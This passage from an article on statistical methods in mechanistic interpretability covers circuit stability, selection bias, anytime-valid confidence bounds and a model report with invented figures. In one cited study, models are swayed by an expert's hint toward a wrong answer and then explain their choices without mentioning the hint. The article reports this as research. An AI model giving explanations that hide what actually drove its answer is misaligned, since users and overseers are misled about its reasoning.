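The zero in the second audit is very weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and nobody would expect an abstract to contain a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, giving the same answer 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.43 for the use of performance measures. Lin and Liu see the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally come from a vague coding rule or too little text. They don't offer either sample as an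 estimate for the whole field, and the case for disclosure doesn't depend on one.

### Don't validation experiments test the assumptions?

Researchers arguably already test some of these assumptions without calling them assumptions. For example, Wang and colleagues' completeness check showed that their IOI circuit is incomplete. The first audit nevertheless lists their paper as having no test that could have refuted its assumptions, which looks like a mistake.

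Lin and Liu argue that the usual measures establish relevance but don't test the assumptions. A patch can have a large effect through a dormant route, and a high interchange intervention accuracy can come from a match that the search algorithm created. They are right about those measures, but their criticism doesn't apply to every validation experiment. An experiment tests an assumption if its result would probably be different were the assumption false. Wang and colleagues' completeness check does this, but measuring the size of a patch's effect usually doesn't.

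*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much a well-chosen control can matter. In its experiments, telling three models that an expert favoured a wrong answer made them choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models then explained their choices, usually without mentioning the expert. Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence that the models use their internal representations of the hint while writing these explanations.

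In one model, a direction fitted to identify the hinted option predicted it very well, and intervening along that direction had a clearly larger effect than intervening along a comparable random one. But when Eftekharizadeh used the same procedure to fit a direction to scrambled labels, intervening along it reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on which option the hint named. The model may still use the hint at another site or in another form, which a failed control of this kind doesn't rule out.

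Researchers can also test whether a readout is adequate. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took pairs of equally large circuits from four automated search methods and scored them by KL divergence from the full model. They then checked the circuits' answers on new prompts. On three tasks, they counted the circuit that gave the full model's answer more often as better. On the fourth, which calls for a later year, they counted the circuit that gave a later year more often as better. The KL score favoured the worse circuit in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

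Some small disagreements are to be expected, because the score compares whole probability distributions and the check uses only the answers. But the disagreement can be much larger. When Geng and colleagues altered a published circuit for completing a sentence with a later year and scored the variants by zero ablation, the worse variant scored better in 53.4% of pairs. In those pairs, the variant with the better score gave a later year 25.5 percentage points less often on average than the other.

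### One average, several mechanisms

The effect of a patch on a single pair of prompts can be measured exactly. A claim about a task covers all the prompts one might have used, so the investigator can only estimate the effect, usually with an average. If a head has an effect of 2 logits on half the prompts and none on the rest, the average is 1 logit, although the effect is not 1 logit on any prompt.

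On the IOI task, the circuit can differ between prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying which earlier outputs made each head attend where it did. The circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names in GPT-2, and according to smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. The same head could receive different information in different groups, so a list of important heads would not show this difference.

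Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found an even sharper division in GPT-2 small's subject–verb agreement. The sentence templates formed two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways.

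Circuits with different connections can still share a mechanism, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper varied the words but kept the task's format, so its result doesn't refute the findings on templates. It does suggest testing them by running the circuit from one template on prompts from another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher describe one such case, in which a patch meant to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones on another sentence.

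### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Averages also mislead when the investigator uses the same prompts to choose a component and measure its effect. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads has any average effect on some readout, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 logits. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 144 estimates will average about 0.26 logits. A paper that reported only this head would seem to have found an effect, but the head's expected effect on new prompts is zero.

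Physicists face the same problem when they search many energies for a new particle. According to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), the oldest and simplest remedy is to use one part of the data to choose what to test and another part to test it. Real effects are then harder to detect because each part is smaller. This often matters little for patching, because researchers can generate more prompts from a template.

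Eftekharizadeh applies the rule to the choice of layer. Investigators who pick the layer where an intervention works and then report that it works there are presenting a search as a test. The study therefore used one set of questions to develop each method, another to settle choices such as the site, and a third for a single final analysis.

### How stable are discovered circuits?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much chance affects a circuit. They computed the exact patching effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was typically about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

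They then repeated automated circuit searches on 100 resampled datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts. They scored each pair of circuits by dividing the number of connections the circuits shared by the number found in either. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 14 would score 14/26, or 0.54. The average score over three models and three tasks was 0.561.

Overlap was higher with new datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799) than with resampling. The higher figure for new datasets is odd, since a new dataset of the same size should contain about as much sampling noise as a resampled one. The averages also aren't fully comparable, because the paraphrasing test left out subject–verb agreement. They therefore don't justify concluding that circuits are more robust to new wording than to resampling.

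Changing the search settings had the largest effect. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the overlap with a reference circuit fell as low as 0.086 on the year task and 0.071 on the IOI task. But these circuits are very small. The year-task circuits had 10 and 28 connections, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger had contained the smaller. The IOI circuits also gave a different answer from the model on about 70% of prompts, and disagreement between circuits that already fail as explanations is weak evidence about how stable a good explanation would be.

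Méloux and colleagues do not treat instability as proof that no single circuit exists, because part of it may come from small samples and poor approximations. Wu, Tonin and Cevher support this explanation by showing that a better scoring method often finds more stable circuits. Even unlimited prompts would not solve the separate problem that several explanations can fit one network. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

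### Bounds that survive early stopping

Many investigators look at their results while an experiment is running and stop when the answer seems clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't valid under this practice, because every look is another chance to be misled. Asiaee adapts a statistical method that solves the problem for any score between 0 and 1:

1. State the population of prompts, the population of interventions and the score. The target is the average score over both populations.
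2. Divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible looks. Look number $n$ gets a share of $6/(\pi^2 n^2)$, so the first gets 3.04 percentage points, the second 0.76 and the third 0.34. However many looks there are, the shares never add up to more than 5.
3. After $n$ runs, compute an interval around the average that is wide enough for that look's share of the error:

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

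With probability at least 95%, all of these intervals contain the true average, so the investigator may stop at any time. After 2,000 runs, the interval extends 0.070 to each side. If the number of runs had been fixed at 2,000 in advance, the interval would extend 0.030.

Another version of the method gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. It assigns each possible value of the true average an imaginary gambler who bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times their starting money. The interval excludes any value whose gambler has reached that amount. In tests on the IOI task, this version reduced the half-width after 2,000 runs to about 0.005.

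The method also lets an investigator test suspected failures more often, provided they reweight the results. Suppose the target population contains equal shares of interventions A and B, which have average scores of 1.0 and 0.6, so the true average is 0.8. If the investigator runs B 80% of the time, the plain average drops to 0.68. Multiplying A's scores by 0.5/0.2 and B's by 0.5/0.8 restores 0.8. The investigator must set the sampling shares before seeing the next score and keep running every intervention in the population often enough that no weight becomes very large.

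None of this corrects for picking the best of many components. The simplest correction further divides the allowed error rate by the number of components, so each of 144 heads gets 0.035% instead of 5%.

Asiaee applied the method to five sets of heads in GPT-2 small, restoring each set's clean outputs on corrupted IOI prompts. The sets had 3 to 13 heads, and their average recoveries ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. For the three Name Mover Heads alone, 110 runs were enough to establish a recovery of at least 0.90. These heads write the name into the output, so restoring them supplies the result of the earlier steps without showing how the model performs them. The recovery score is also capped at 1, so it doesn't show when a circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does.

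The choice of interventions matters just as much. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee removed half the units of one layer and compared the reduced network with the original while swapping states between images. The two agreed in 99.0% of cases when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Each figure is correct for its own population of interventions. Asiaee acknowledges that the bounds solve how to estimate a score but not whether the explanation captures the causal structure.

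### What a complete report looks like

The following report describes an imaginary experiment on where a model processes the location of landmarks. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Model | A 12-layer open-weight model, with the exact version and numerical precision |
| Access | Local copy; all states readable and writable |
| Site | Output of the layer 4 MLP block at the last token of the landmark's name, chosen from 12 blocks on 50 separate prompt pairs |
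| Prompts | 100 new pairs of the form "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", all in English, with each landmark used once |
| Replacement | The block's output on the other prompt of the pair |
| Readout | Logit of the clean prompt's city minus logit of the corrupted prompt's city |
| Total effect | 6.0 logits |
| Denoising | 4.2 logits, 95% interval 3.8 to 4.6, for a sample size fixed in advance |
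| Noising | 2.4 logits, so the interaction effect is −1.8 |
| Variation | Denoising gives 4.8 logits for capitals and 3.6 for other cities |
| Untested assumptions | No other component can do the same job; the patch activates no dormant route; no third city gains more than the two in the readout |
| Untested settings | Other sentence forms, other languages and other models, including closed ones |

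These results support the claim that, on prompts of this form, restoring the block's output recovers 70% of the difference between the two runs. They don't yet show that the block looks up the city, because its output might identify the landmark and leave the lookup to a later layer. The investigator could test this by inserting the same output into a run on "The Colosseum was completed in". If the answer moves towards the year the Eiffel Tower was finished, the output carries more than the name of a city.
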